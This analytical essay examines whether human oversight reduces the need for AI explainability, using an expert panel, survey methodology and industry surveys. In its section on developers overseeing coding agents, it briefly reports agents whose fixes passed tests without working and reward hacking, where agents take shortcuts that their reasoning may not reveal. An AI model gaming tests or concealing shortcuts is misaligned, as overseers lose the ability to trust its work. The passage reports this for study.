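Škopac, Sonna and Dias make the more modest claim that explanations help with oversight. Škopac says it is much harder to guide or adjust a system without understanding how it makes decisions. Dias thinks explanations make it easier to spot outliers and errors. In the experiments, highlighted routes through large mazes did this, but most heat maps did not. Sonna gives the example of finding bias or discrimination. Finding these usually requires looking at many outputs together, which the experiments hardly tested.

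Chow makes the most direct case that oversight and explainability are complements, arguing that more oversight may increase the need for explainability. If a bank lets its model decide alone, applicants may need explanations, but there are no reviewers who need them. If the bank then hires officers to review refusals, they need information to judge each one. Whether they need an explanation of the model depends on the task, since the applicant's payment records might help them more.

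Chesterman worries that people who are only nominally in the loop will get used to approving what they can't understand. That would happen over months or years on the job, but most of the experiments lasted a single session. A bank could test the prediction by giving explanations to half of its officers for a year, planting errors throughout, and comparing how fast the two groups' detection rates fell. The officers with explanations might not do better, since written reasons seem to have made screeners at MIT Solve check less.

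Carrier says that oversight and explainability serve "immensely different purposes", so nobody should treat them as trade-offs or substitutes. MIT Sloan Management Review says they are complementary because their purposes differ, but two things can have different purposes without being more valuable together. For example, a car should have brakes to prevent accidents and a number plate so people can identify it afterwards, but neither makes the other work better. If explainability and oversight are like this, they are independent.

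Monteiro argues that explainability not only helps overseers but also lets people understand and challenge decisions about themselves. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW adds that developers need it to debug systems and regulators need it to ensure compliance. Ana's refused loan supports them both, since she needed to know which figure the bank had used, whatever her loan officer could see. But these points are compatible with the provocation, which is only that oversight *reduces* the need for explainability. If overseers catch most errors by other means, they need fewer explanations, even if Ana still needs hers. Monteiro's reason works better as an answer to the question in the article's subtitle, which is whether oversight can "replace" the need for explainability.

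The argument from trust has little to do with oversight. Dias says that users will trust systems only if they are explainable. That may be true, but an overseer's job includes distrusting a system when it is wrong. In a remark the article also links to trust, Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq says that people look for "satisfying explanations" that match their gut feeling or expertise, and that these differ from the computational explanations AI systems often give. This is a good reason to be wary of satisfying explanations, because an overseer has no cause to look again when an explanation matches her gut feeling.

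### What if nobody can explain the system?

Some panellists had doubts about explainability itself. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered said that people must specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. He could reasonably reject the provocation for the radiologist who reads head CT scans and accept it for the safety officer in the same hospital.

Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki said explainability comes in many forms. One is a clear description of how a system behaves, and he thinks some modern systems have become far too complex for people to insist on that. Other forms may still be possible. For example, the bank could tell Ana that its model would have approved her at 30%, without describing the whole model.

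Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management went further and called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI reasoning systems now rival the human brain in complexity. In an earlier round of the panel, she supported the EU AI Act in general but thought its transparency requirement was "set up to fail", according to *Katia Walsh*, MIT Sloan Management Review's page of her answers. She argued that people don't have that kind of transparency into human decisions either. She suggested other ways to make AI fair, including more diverse data, humans in the loop, stress tests for accuracy and bias, and validation by other machines.

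Walsh's comparison with the brain partly undermines her argument, since people can give checkable reasons for a decision without knowing how their brains reached it. Complexity rules out a full account of the mechanism, but few overseers need one. Someone who shares Walsh's view could also have chosen any answer on the panel's scale, because people can need something that nobody can give them.

If Walsh and Leopold are both right, nobody can effectively oversee a complex AI system, since oversight relies on explanations and none are available. Organisations would have to keep such systems out of important decisions or use them without effective oversight. Škopac avoids this dilemma. She accepts that explainability is sometimes impossible, and says strong oversight and domain expertise are then critical. So she must think overseers can do useful work without explanations, which Leopold's claim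 rules out.

Škopac says that oversight doesn't take away the need for explainability, although she may seem to be treating it as a substitute here. The two statements are compatible, because oversight can be the best safeguard left when explanations are missing and still work better when they are available.

### What the article recommends

MIT Sloan Management Review makes four recommendations based on the panel and its own experience. The first is to design systems that people can oversee. A system should present evidence for or against its results, keep detailed logs, flag decisions that someone more senior should see, and show confidence scores or other context. Only the evidence resembles an explanation, so although the panel emphasized explainability, most of these features give overseers other ways to know when to step in.

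It also advises organisations to compare how often reviewers reject outputs in practice with how often they did in testing. This could reveal the rubber-stamping that Gupta and Chesterman fear. If reviewers rejected 8% of outputs in testing and now reject 1%, they may have stopped checking, but the system may also have improved or the cases may have become easier. Planting a few errors would help to tell these explanations apart.

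The second recommendation is to train overseers in AI generally and in the particular system they use. Expertise in the subject isn't enough, because they also need to know the system's limitations, biases and typical failures. The warning that made people's ratings of skin-image predictions more realistic gives this recommendation some support.

Third, organisations should decide when an overseer has to review an explanation. The article suggests always reviewing explanations for uses such as counterintuitive medical diagnoses, while oversight of stock levels or prices could be less frequent. But a hospital that reviewed explanations only when a diagnosis was counterintuitive would miss errors that look right, such as when the classifier mistook a lopsided but harmless mole for melanoma.

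The article also raises the question of how organisations can avoid "explainability theater", presumably meaning explanations that are mainly for show. Such explanations could become common at the company of a compliance officer quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, who says that engineers and compliance teams there go through a checklist and nobody independent verifies the result.

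The fourth recommendation is to avoid an illusion of control. Chow used that phrase for oversight without explanations, but the article applies it to explanations too. An organisation that stresses explainability where it is barely feasible can feel more in control than it is, just as superficial oversight can be mistaken for accountability. The article advises organisations to evaluate how explainability and oversight actually work in their own setting and adjust. This advice fits the experiments better than the panel's stronger claims do, because it leaves open whether a given explanation will help.

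### Experts who answered other questions

The same series returned to the human side of oversight in 2026. According to a paraphrase in Career Ahead's *Beyond Verification*, 84% of the panel agreed that responsible AI efforts fail without cultivating human expertise for verification. The statement is about what reviewers know and doesn't mention explanations, so someone could agree with it whether they want experts to redo the system's work or to read its reasons.

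Öykü Işik objected that AI is valuable for its speed and scale, so relying too much on human judgement could create bottlenecks. Career Ahead's *The Human Element in Responsible AI Governance* reports a concern that companies delegating verification to AI may lose the expertise they need to audit it. This matters for Škopac's position because she counts on domain expertise where explanations are impossible. A doctor who has stopped reading scans can no longer compare the system's output with her own reading. Like a lay person, she might also struggle to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

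Health care has a much larger consensus document, the FUTURE-AI guideline, which 117 experts from 50 countries produced and Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in radiology, describes it as based on a Delphi consensus. In a Delphi process, experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. The experts agreed on six principles for making medical AI trustworthy and ready for use: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

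Human oversight isn't one of the six, but many of the guideline's 30 best practices would help overseers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, mentions calibrated estimates of uncertainty, regular audits for declining performance, logs of the system's predictions and of clinical decisions, and training for users. An overseer could use all of these without any explanation of the system's outputs. The guideline is good evidence that experts want explainability in medical AI, but they could want it for patients, developers or regulators as much as for overseers.

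*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of a smaller group, 18 experts who all became co-authors. They met for three days in Lausanne in 2022 and then worked through five cases in writing. Most were based in Europe, and philosophy was the most common background. They wanted to clarify what trust in medical AI means, so the link between explanation and oversight came up only incidentally.

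One of their cases is a system that reads chest X-rays. It writes the whole report itself for scans it classifies as normal and sends the rest to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 scans from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8%, so it would miss about two in every thousand abnormal scans, and it correctly cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. No radiologist has to look at the scans it clears, so no overseer would read an explanation of those reports at the time, and the hospital has to rely on validation and later audits.

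For diagnostic AI in general, Starke and colleagues note that a lack of explainability limits doctors' ability to recheck an output. They also cite evidence that doctors don't necessarily see this as a problem if the system has been properly validated and they have other detailed information about it. Richard Benjamins, a member of the 2025 panel, is stricter. He says it "does not feel professionally correct" for a doctor to accept an error rate without understanding the reason for a diagnosis. The evidence about what doctors find acceptable doesn't refute Benjamins, who is talking about what they should accept, and it doesn't show whether they catch the system's mistakes.

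The researchers who developed the three-level framework of oversight came closest to asking about the link itself. They met in 2025 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The centre's outline of the seminar calls the conditions for effective oversight "ill-understood". Among the urgent questions, it lists whether explainability and visualisation can help people understand what a system can and can't do. Even after the seminar, Gaube and colleagues went no further than "may be" a prerequisite. Researchers who study overseers were thus more cautious than Leopold or Gupta, though probably in part because people hedge more in academic papers than in magazine quotations.

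### What developers do with coding agents

Interviews can show what overseers look for when they decide for themselves how to oversee a system. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks with tools. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked how developers oversee agents and what they find difficult, but did not ask whether oversight requires explanations.

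The developers described at least four kinds of oversight work: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. The first two happen before there is any output to explain. A developer who goes through a plan learns what the agent intends to do, and perhaps why, but she can judge whether the steps would work without knowing what led the agent to propose them.

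Developers found the finished code difficult to review and began treating test results as guarantees that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. This doesn't quite match Gupta's view that people either understand how a system reached its conclusions or rubber-stamp them. A developer who runs tests is checking something, even if she doesn't know why the agent wrote the code as it did.

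However, Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies in which agents' repairs passed the tests but didn't work properly. They also cite research on reward hacking, in which agents take shortcuts to score well, and infer that users have to review how an agent works as well as what it produces. A developer who suspects a shortcut could run tests the agent hasn't seen, read the code, or read the agent's reasoning, though the reasoning may not mention the shortcut.

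The 17 developers were experienced, and the researchers deliberately chose heavy users at well-resourced companies. If they find an agent's code hard to review, a small-business owner who asks an agent to build payroll software will probably find it harder. She may be unable to read the code or write a good test, so a plain account of how the program handles overtime and sick pay could be the only thing she can check.

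## What can a figure such as "77% disagree" show?

MIT Sloan Management Review arrived at 77% by choosing a panel, wording a statement, offering a set of answers, and adding the people who disagreed to those who strongly disagreed. It called the total "a clear majority", which is accurate if 23 of 30 experts disagreed. Different choices at any of these steps could have led to a different headline, even if no expert's opinion had changed.

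### Thirty invited experts

Readers may take the 77% as an estimate of what AI experts in general think. If the 30 were a random sample of those experts, a statistician could calculate how far off the estimate might be. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share who disagreed, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 23 out of 30, this comes to 73.6% plus or minus 14.6 points, or about 59% to 88%. A random sample of this size would therefore be good evidence that most experts reject the statement, but not that three quarters do.

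Even this is only an illustration, because the organisers invited the panel instead of drawing it at random. The formula accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for bias in who gets invited. Suppose 60% of all experts reject the statement, and organisers are twice as likely to invite those who do, perhaps because people who speak publicly about responsible AI tend to favour explanations. About 75% of the panel would then reject it. A larger panel chosen in the same way wouldn't remove this bias. If 230 of 300 people rejected the statement, the interval would narrow to between 72% and 81%, with the true figure of 60% still well outside it.

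It is also unclear who belongs to the population of AI experts, since nobody keeps a list. If the figure only describes how these 30 people answered, it has no sampling error and needs no interval.

### What did the 23 reject?

People with very different views could disagree that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability.

| View | Why someone who holds it could disagree | Does it make the two inseparable? |
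|---|---|---|
| Overseers can't work without explanations | Oversight creates a need for explanations | Only in one direction |
| Explanations help overseers, who could manage without them | Oversight makes explanations more valuable | No |
| The two do unrelated jobs | Oversight leaves the need unchanged | No |
| People have a right to an explanation of decisions about them | The right doesn't depend on who was watching | No |
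| Nobody needs AI systems to be explainable | There is no need to reduce | No |

The statement treats explainability and human oversight as substitutes, so someone who disagrees with it may believe that they are complements or that they are independent. It doesn't cover whether oversight is useless without explanations, or explanations without oversight, and both would have to be true if the two were literally inseparable.

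Agreement would have been ambiguous too. An expert who thinks overseers are effective only if they have explanations might agree, reasoning that an organisation with effective oversight must already have explanations and doesn't need more.

MIT Sloan Management Review concludes that explainability and human oversight are complementary and attributes this view to the whole majority, but only five of the panellists it quotes say so in roughly those words. Others in the majority may well agree, but their rejection of the statement doesn't show that they do.

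This problem affects agree/disagree questions in general. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) gives the example "I am generally a happy person". Someone could disagree because she is unhappy, because she is neither happy nor unhappy, or because she is always happy and finds "generally" too weak. "Strongly" is also unclear, since some people use it to express an extreme position and others to express certainty. An expert who is certain that oversight makes no difference to the need for explanations might choose "strongly disagree", although her view lies midway between "reduces" and "increases".

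### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris and colleagues describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Agreeable people may want to avoid friction. Others may assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to know better. People who answer without much thought may look for reasons why a statement is true and stop when they find one.

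Acquiescence would have pushed the panel towards agreeing, so it can't explain why most of them disagreed. If anything, 77% is slightly too low. In the 2026 round, 84% agreed that responsible AI efforts fail without human expertise, and acquiescence would have made that figure too high. The two percentages are therefore not quite comparable, even though they come from the same series.

Researchers can measure acquiescence with a split-ballot test, which gives randomly assigned groups different wordings of a statement. In one version that Saris and colleagues used, one group read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with their patient before deciding on it, and another read that doctors rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with "usually" should equal the share who disagree with "rarely". If a larger share agree with "usually", some people are probably agreeing out of habit.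 The test isn't perfect, because someone who thinks doctors do this about half the time could disagree with both statements.

In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) gave different groups of Americans opposite versions of the same claim. For example, some judged the false statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others judged the statement that he had not. Across many such claims, the wording changed the share who accepted the claim by about 5 percentage points on a high-quality survey panel and by about 12 on a poorer one. On the poorer panel, people with postgraduate degrees also seemed especially prone to acquiescence, but this result disappeared on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues attribute it to careless and fraudulent answers, including from people who had probably lied about their degrees.

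Invited experts are presumably more careful than paid survey respondents. If the wording effect among them is also about 5 points, and acquiescence shifts each version's result by half of that, it changed the panel's result by 2.5 points, which is less than one person in 30.

The statement's slant may matter more. It presents a popular safeguard as less necessary, and the panellists knew that their names and employers could appear next to their answers. The head of responsible AI at a bank might hesitate to agree in public, even if she privately thinks that her reviewers work well using error rates and payment records. Most panellists might have agreed with a statement that leaned the other way, such as "Overseers can't do their job without explanations", and the headline figure would then have been for agreement.

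A split-ballot test would be of little use on this panel because, with only 15 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 30 points. Cruz and colleagues recommend randomising the wording if an agree/disagree question is unavoidable. In most cases, though, they prefer to show people both statements and ask which is more likely to be true, a method that would work as well with 30 people as with 3,000.

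Another solution is to replace the statement with a direct question. In the European Social Survey, Saris and colleagues compared the statements about doctors with a question about how often doctors discuss a treatment, answered on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". They estimated each format's quality, meaning how much of the variation in answers reflected people's actual opinions. Across 14 countries, quality averaged 0.74 for the direct question, 0.37 for the statement with "usually" and 0.20 for the one with "rarely".

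The direct format did not help with every topic. Its quality was only 0.21 for a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, probably because patients can't know this. AI experts who have never watched an overseer at work may be in a similar position when asked what overseers need.

### Two panels with the same headline

Combining "disagree" and "strongly disagree" hides how far apart people are. Here are two invented panels of 30 people that would both produce the figure "77% disagree".

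| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 7 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Panel B | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Most people on panel A mildly reject the statement, while panel B is split into two groups at opposite ends of the scale. The Wilson interval is the same for both, because it uses only the total who disagreed.

In 2007, William Tastle and Mark Wierman proposed a consensus measure that can tell such panels apart. According to Ruedin, in *consensus*, the manual page for a program that calculates it, the measure is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people split evenly between the two extremes. Number the answers from 1 to 5. The formula is then

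Cns = 1 + Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1 − |*X*ᵢ − *μ*| / *d*),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose answer *X*ᵢ, *μ* is the mean answer and *d* is the width of the scale, here 5 − 1 = 4. The manual for the statistics software Stan gives the same formula the other way round, as a measure of "dissention" that equals 1 minus the consensus.

The mean on panel A is 2.17, so the calculation goes as follows.

| Answer | Share of panel | Distance from the mean, divided by 4 | Logarithm | Share × logarithm |
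|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.292 | −0.498 | −0.116 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.042 | −0.061 | −0.033 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.208 | −0.337 | −0.034 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.458 | −0.885 | −0.088 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.708 | −1.778 | −0.059 |

The last column adds up to −0.33, so panel A's consensus is about 0.67. The logarithm makes distant answers count heavily, so the one person who strongly agrees lowers the score more than the 16 who simply disagree.

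On panel B the mean is 1.93. The 23 people at one end contribute −0.294 and the seven at the other end −0.490. Adding these to 1 gives a consensus of about 0.22. Thirty people spread evenly over all five answers would score about 0.43, so by this measure panel B is more divided than a panel with no majority.

An organisation seeking advice could reasonably follow the majority on panel A, but on panel B it should first find out why seven people strongly agree. They might all work with systems whose outputs are easy to check, in which case both groups could be right about the systems they know.

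The measure treats the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "disagree" to "neither", which nobody has shown. It also doesn't reflect which answer people agree on, so a panel of 30 who all answered "neither" would score a perfect 1. In *Extending the Consensus Measure*, Tastle and Tastle adapted the formula to compare answers with a chosen point on the scale, such as "strongly disagree", instead of with the mean.

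### When does a majority become a consensus?

Health researchers have often faced this question because they write clinical guidelines using Delphi surveys, the multi-round questionnaires used to develop FUTURE-AI. They typically use these surveys to reach a consensus, so they have to define what counts as one.

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) found that, in a random sample of 100 Delphi studies, 98 claimed to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 later studies that defined consensus. Most required a certain percentage of experts to agree, but that percentage ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The common thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 75% (49) and 80% (67).

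A result of 77% would pass the first two and fail the third. On a panel of 30, each person accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so one more expert on the majority side would have made the result 80%, and one fewer would have made it 73%, below the median threshold.

Researchers often justify their threshold by citing earlier research. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted 75% because a review had found this to be the median threshold. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* chose 85% because its panel was small. It sent statements with 70% to 85% agreement to another round, so a statement with 77% agreement would have needed further consideration.

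The threshold is only one part of the rule. In 45% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, researchers added neighbouring answers together, as MIT Sloan Management Review did, and in 14% they counted only a single answer. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* also required that fewer than 10% of the experts strongly oppose the statement. When applied to disagreement, these rules give conflicting results for the two invented panels.

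| Rule for a consensus against the statement | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% disagree or strongly disagree | Yes | Yes |
| At least 80% disagree or strongly disagree | No | No |
| At least 75% choose the same answer | No (53%) | Yes (77%) |
| At least 75% disagree or strongly disagree, and under 10% strongly agree | Yes (3%) | No (23%) |

The review *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* explains part of the confusion by distinguishing agreement with the statement from agreement among participants, both of which are called consensus. A percentage measures the first, and Tastle and Wierman's formula measures the second.

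A researcher who chooses a rule for consensus after seeing the results can usually find one that fits them. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews, reports that in one review 89% of authors had defined consensus in advance, but in three others fewer than half had.

Repeating the questions can also produce agreement that has little to do with the arguments. Experts who see that most of the group disagrees with them may reconsider for good reasons or simply go along. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. A Delphi organiser who told the panel that 77% had rejected the statement might therefore get a larger majority in the next round without offering any new arguments. Some experts may also side with the majority just to end the survey.

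People also drop out between rounds. The median study in the review began with 31 experts and finished with 26. If 22 of 31 experts agree in the first round, agreement is 71%. If five of the other nine then leave and nobody changes their mind, agreement rises to 85%.

Delphi surveys can still be useful, because experts who see each other's reasons can correct real mistakes. But a survey's report should give the result of every round and the number of people who dropped out. A panel that answers only once avoids the pressure to conform, though its members cannot learn from each other.

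### Fifty statements about AI companies

A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, gives a more detailed account of expert opinion. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied (55.4%). The experts rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know".

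On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement. Seven practices had 98% agreement, including outside audits of models and risk assessments before release.

Schuett and colleagues reported how many people they invited, so readers can work out how much the missing answers could matter. Of the 51 people who answered, 50 (98%) were in favour of risk assessments. Even if all 41 experts who didn't reply had disagreed, 50 of 92 (54%) would still have been in favour. This result is much firmer than an average panel figure, but it applies only to the people invited, and the researchers admit that their list probably favoured experts they already knew.

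About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. They gave an average rating of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. Weighting the three groups equally would have lowered the overall average only from 1.39 to about 1.35, so the mix of respondents made little difference.

The wording probably mattered more. Nearly all the statements began in effect with "AGI labs should", so any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would have raised agreement with all of those statements. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised it too. Agreeing that companies should take "extensive measures" to assess risks is easier than agreeing on who should assess them and what result should stop a release.

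A quarter of respondents chose "I don't know" for a statement about enterprise risk management, and the researchers concluded that they should have explained the term better. Without that option, many of them might have chosen "neither" or agreed out of politeness.

The way an analyst treats "neither" and "don't know" answers can greatly change the headline percentage. On whether a company should notify its competitors before it releases a powerful model, the published percentages correspond to 16 people who agreed, five who disagreed, 11 who chose "neither" and six who didn't know. Agreement is 42% among all 38 respondents, 50% if the analyst excludes those who didn't know, and 76% if the analyst also excludes those who chose "neither".

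None of the 50 statements concerned explainability, although one respondent suggested adding mandatory interpretability standards. Several concerned oversight, including one about emergency plans to switch off systems or override their outputs. Even if the list had included statements on both topics and nearly everyone had agreed with them, that would not have shown whether explainability and oversight are linked.

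### What a panel is good for

One could defend the MIT Sloan Management Review panel on the grounds that it was meant to draw out reasons, not to estimate what experts in general think. The organisers wanted to understand how companies put responsible AI into practice, and they gave the panellists a provocative statement to respond to. Yan Chow's argument that more oversight can increase the need for explanations would be worth considering even if none of the other 29 panellists had thought of it.

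This is a good defence, because thirty people are too few to estimate a percentage precisely but enough to find most of the common arguments. If one expert in ten would raise a point, a random group of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such expert. For a point that only one in twenty would raise, the chance is 79%. Organisers who deliberately invite people from different industries and countries may do better than a random draw.

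Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, didn't ask for reasons, so they can't tell whether people who were unenthusiastic about notifying competitors thought it undesirable or just unrealistic.

But the defence applies only to the panel's reasons. An organisation that cites the panel for its arguments should repeat them and say who made them. If it cites "77% of experts" to justify buying an explanation tool, it is using the panel as an opinion poll. Organisers who tend to invite people with similar views will miss some arguments as well as get the percentage wrong.

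### A better questionnaire

Each survey question about the link should cover one relationship, in a setting people can picture, with answer options that describe the relationship itself. Here is a version for the radiologist whose AI tool checks head CT scans for bleeding.

| Question | Answers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| If radiologists saw no explanations of the tool's outputs, how many of its errors would they catch? | Almost none, fewer than now, about as many, more | Whether oversight needs explanations |
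| If nobody checked the tool's outputs, how useful would its explanations be? | Not at all, slightly, fairly, very | Whether explanations need oversight |
| If radiologists found other ways to catch more errors, how would the value of explanations to them change? | Fall a lot, fall a little, stay the same, rise a little, rise a lot | Whether the two are substitutes or complements |
| If radiologists caught every error, should patients still be able to get an explanation? | No, only after harm, whenever they ask | Whether there is a separate right |
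| For how many outputs can current methods give an explanation that helps to reveal errors? | Almost none, some, most, almost all | Whether anyone can meet the need |
| In the past month, how often did radiologists where you work look at an explanation before they accepted an output? | Never, sometimes, usually, always | What happens in practice |

Every question should also allow "I don't know" and let respondents give a reason. Only someone who answered "almost none" to the first question and "not at all" to the second would consider explainability and oversight inseparable in this setting. The first question includes "more" as an answer because some explanations make people worse at catching errors, and an expert who has read the experiments should be able to say so.

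The same questions could then cover a safety officer who reviews the tool's monthly error rates, a loan officer who checks refusals, and a developer who reviews an agent's code. If experts gave different answers for the radiologist and the safety officer, a single percentage for "AI systems" would be an average of two different opinions.

Four settings with six questions each make 24 questions. Schuett and colleagues' respondents took a median of 11 minutes to answer up to 50 statements, or about 13 seconds each. These questions are harder, but at 30 seconds each they would take only 12 minutes.

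The organisers should first test the questions on a few people, a step that the Pew Research Center calls essential. They could ask some radiologists to say in their own words what each question means. If half of them count a confidence score as an explanation, the survey needs to define "explanation" before anyone answers. The organisers should also decide in advance what they will call a consensus, and publish how many people they invited and how many chose each answer.

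The last question in the table will probably be the hardest to answer well, because people may not know what their colleagues look at, or may not want to admit that nobody looks. But if the tool logs when someone opens a heat map, the hospital can compare the answers with the log.

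## Do organisations practise what the experts agree on?

A hospital's log of who opened a heat map records behaviour directly, but most evidence about companies comes from asking their managers. The MIT Sloan Management Review article on the expert panel mentions a spring 2025 survey of executives, with 1,221 responses, about how far organisations were addressing responsible AI (the usual business term for policies and checks meant to keep AI safe, fair and lawful). The article reports what 30 experts think about explainability and oversight, but gives no figures for what the executives said about their own organisations.

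BCG, which ran the survey with the magazine, published some of the results in 2026. Among respondents from 70 countries and 29 industries, 85% said their organisation was implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022, but only 25% had a fully mature programme, up from 16%. Nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old. Many companies had started with policies and training, while testing was often underdeveloped or missing. BCG's article has no figure on explainability or human oversight either.

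Most of the panel denied that effective oversight reduces the need for explainability. A company puts this view into practice only if it has effective overseers and still explains its systems, so explaining them without any oversight doesn't qualify.

### An average of 2.3 out of 4

The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, takes its figures on companies from a survey conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. None of the responses came from China.

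The survey places each organisation on a four-level scale of maturity:

1. It has developed basic responsible AI practices.
2. It is integrating them into the organisation.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. It has a comprehensive and proactive programme that is fully operational.

The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Asia-Pacific scored 2.5, Europe 2.3, and North America and Latin America 2.2 each. The typical organisation is therefore still working its practices into the business.

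The score can't show whether an organisation explains or oversees its systems, because McKinsey calculates it from five broad dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents. A company with excellent data security could still reach 2.3 even if nobody checked its systems' outputs. The agent dimension is new, and only about 30% of organisations reach level three or higher on it. Unless McKinsey recalculated the earlier score, the two averages measure slightly different things, and the real improvement may be larger than 0.3.

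The survey also covers which AI risks organisations consider relevant and which they are actively reducing. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Act on it | Acting, for every 100 concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66 |
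| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64 |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% | 73 |

McKinsey writes that the gap between awareness and action is especially large for intellectual property and privacy. In Stanford HAI's published figures, however, those gaps are 11 and 10 percentage points, smaller than the gaps for explainability (13) and unintended actions (15).

A year earlier, 40% considered explainability relevant and 26% acted on it. If each round had about 500 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of up to 6 points, so companies may not have lost interest.

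There is no matching question about human oversight. The closest item is about unintended actions, but a company can reduce that risk without human oversight, for example by denying an AI agent access to the payment system.

### Do the same companies do both?

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) comes closer to covering both subjects. It reports on a larger survey of 1,993 participants in 105 countries, conducted in June and July 2025. Among the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI, 14% reported a negative consequence related to explainability, the second most common problem after inaccuracy (30%). 28% said their organisation was working to reduce explainability risks, compared with 54% for inaccuracy.

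In the same survey, 65% of "high performers" said their organisations had defined how and when a person must validate a model's outputs, compared with 23% of other respondents. High performers were the 109 respondents who credited AI with more than 5% of their organisation's operating profit and said it had brought significant value.

When the two groups are combined by size, about 26% have rules for human validation. Roughly 28% work on explainability, so the share doing both could be anything from zero to 26%. Here are three possibilities for 1,000 companies.

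| | Both | Validation only | Explainability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 260 | 280 | 460 |
| The two are unrelated | 73 | 187 | 207 | 533 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 260 | 0 | 20 | 720 |

The published percentages fit the first and last rows equally well. In the first row, companies either work on explainability or have a validation process, but not both, as if the two were substitutes. In the last row, every company with a validation process also works on explainability, as most of the panel would presumably want.

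None of these surveys reports how many organisations do both. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes McKinsey's next survey, which had 1,719 participants in May and June 2026. It again compares high performers with everyone else on each subject separately. McKinsey asked the same people both questions in 2025, so it could publish how many organisations do both without running another survey.

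Even that table would not show whether explanations and oversight help each other. A large bank with a strict regulator may have both because it has a big compliance department. Researchers would also need to know how many errors reach customers. Suppose that, among otherwise similar companies, 20 errors per 1,000 decisions reach customers with neither safeguard, 19 with explanations alone, 14 with overseers alone and 8 with both. Explanations would then prevent one error per 1,000 decisions without oversight and six with it, so the two would be complements.

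Similarly, the high performers' results don't show that human validation makes AI more profitable, because profitable companies can also afford more reviewers. High performers also reported more negative consequences than other companies. They use AI more widely, which creates more opportunities for failure, and companies that check more outputs will probably find more mistakes.

### What "yes" means in a survey

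Most people who answer these surveys are not overseers. Tinkoff and colleagues report the ranks of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs. Of these, 72% were senior managers or above, and only 195 were individual contributors, meaning employees who don't manage others. Among middle managers and individual contributors, 47% reported at least one strain from a list that included feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI outputs and becoming worse at thinking critically, compared with 31% of those above them. An executive may know that the bank has a review policy but not that loan officers get 18 seconds per case.

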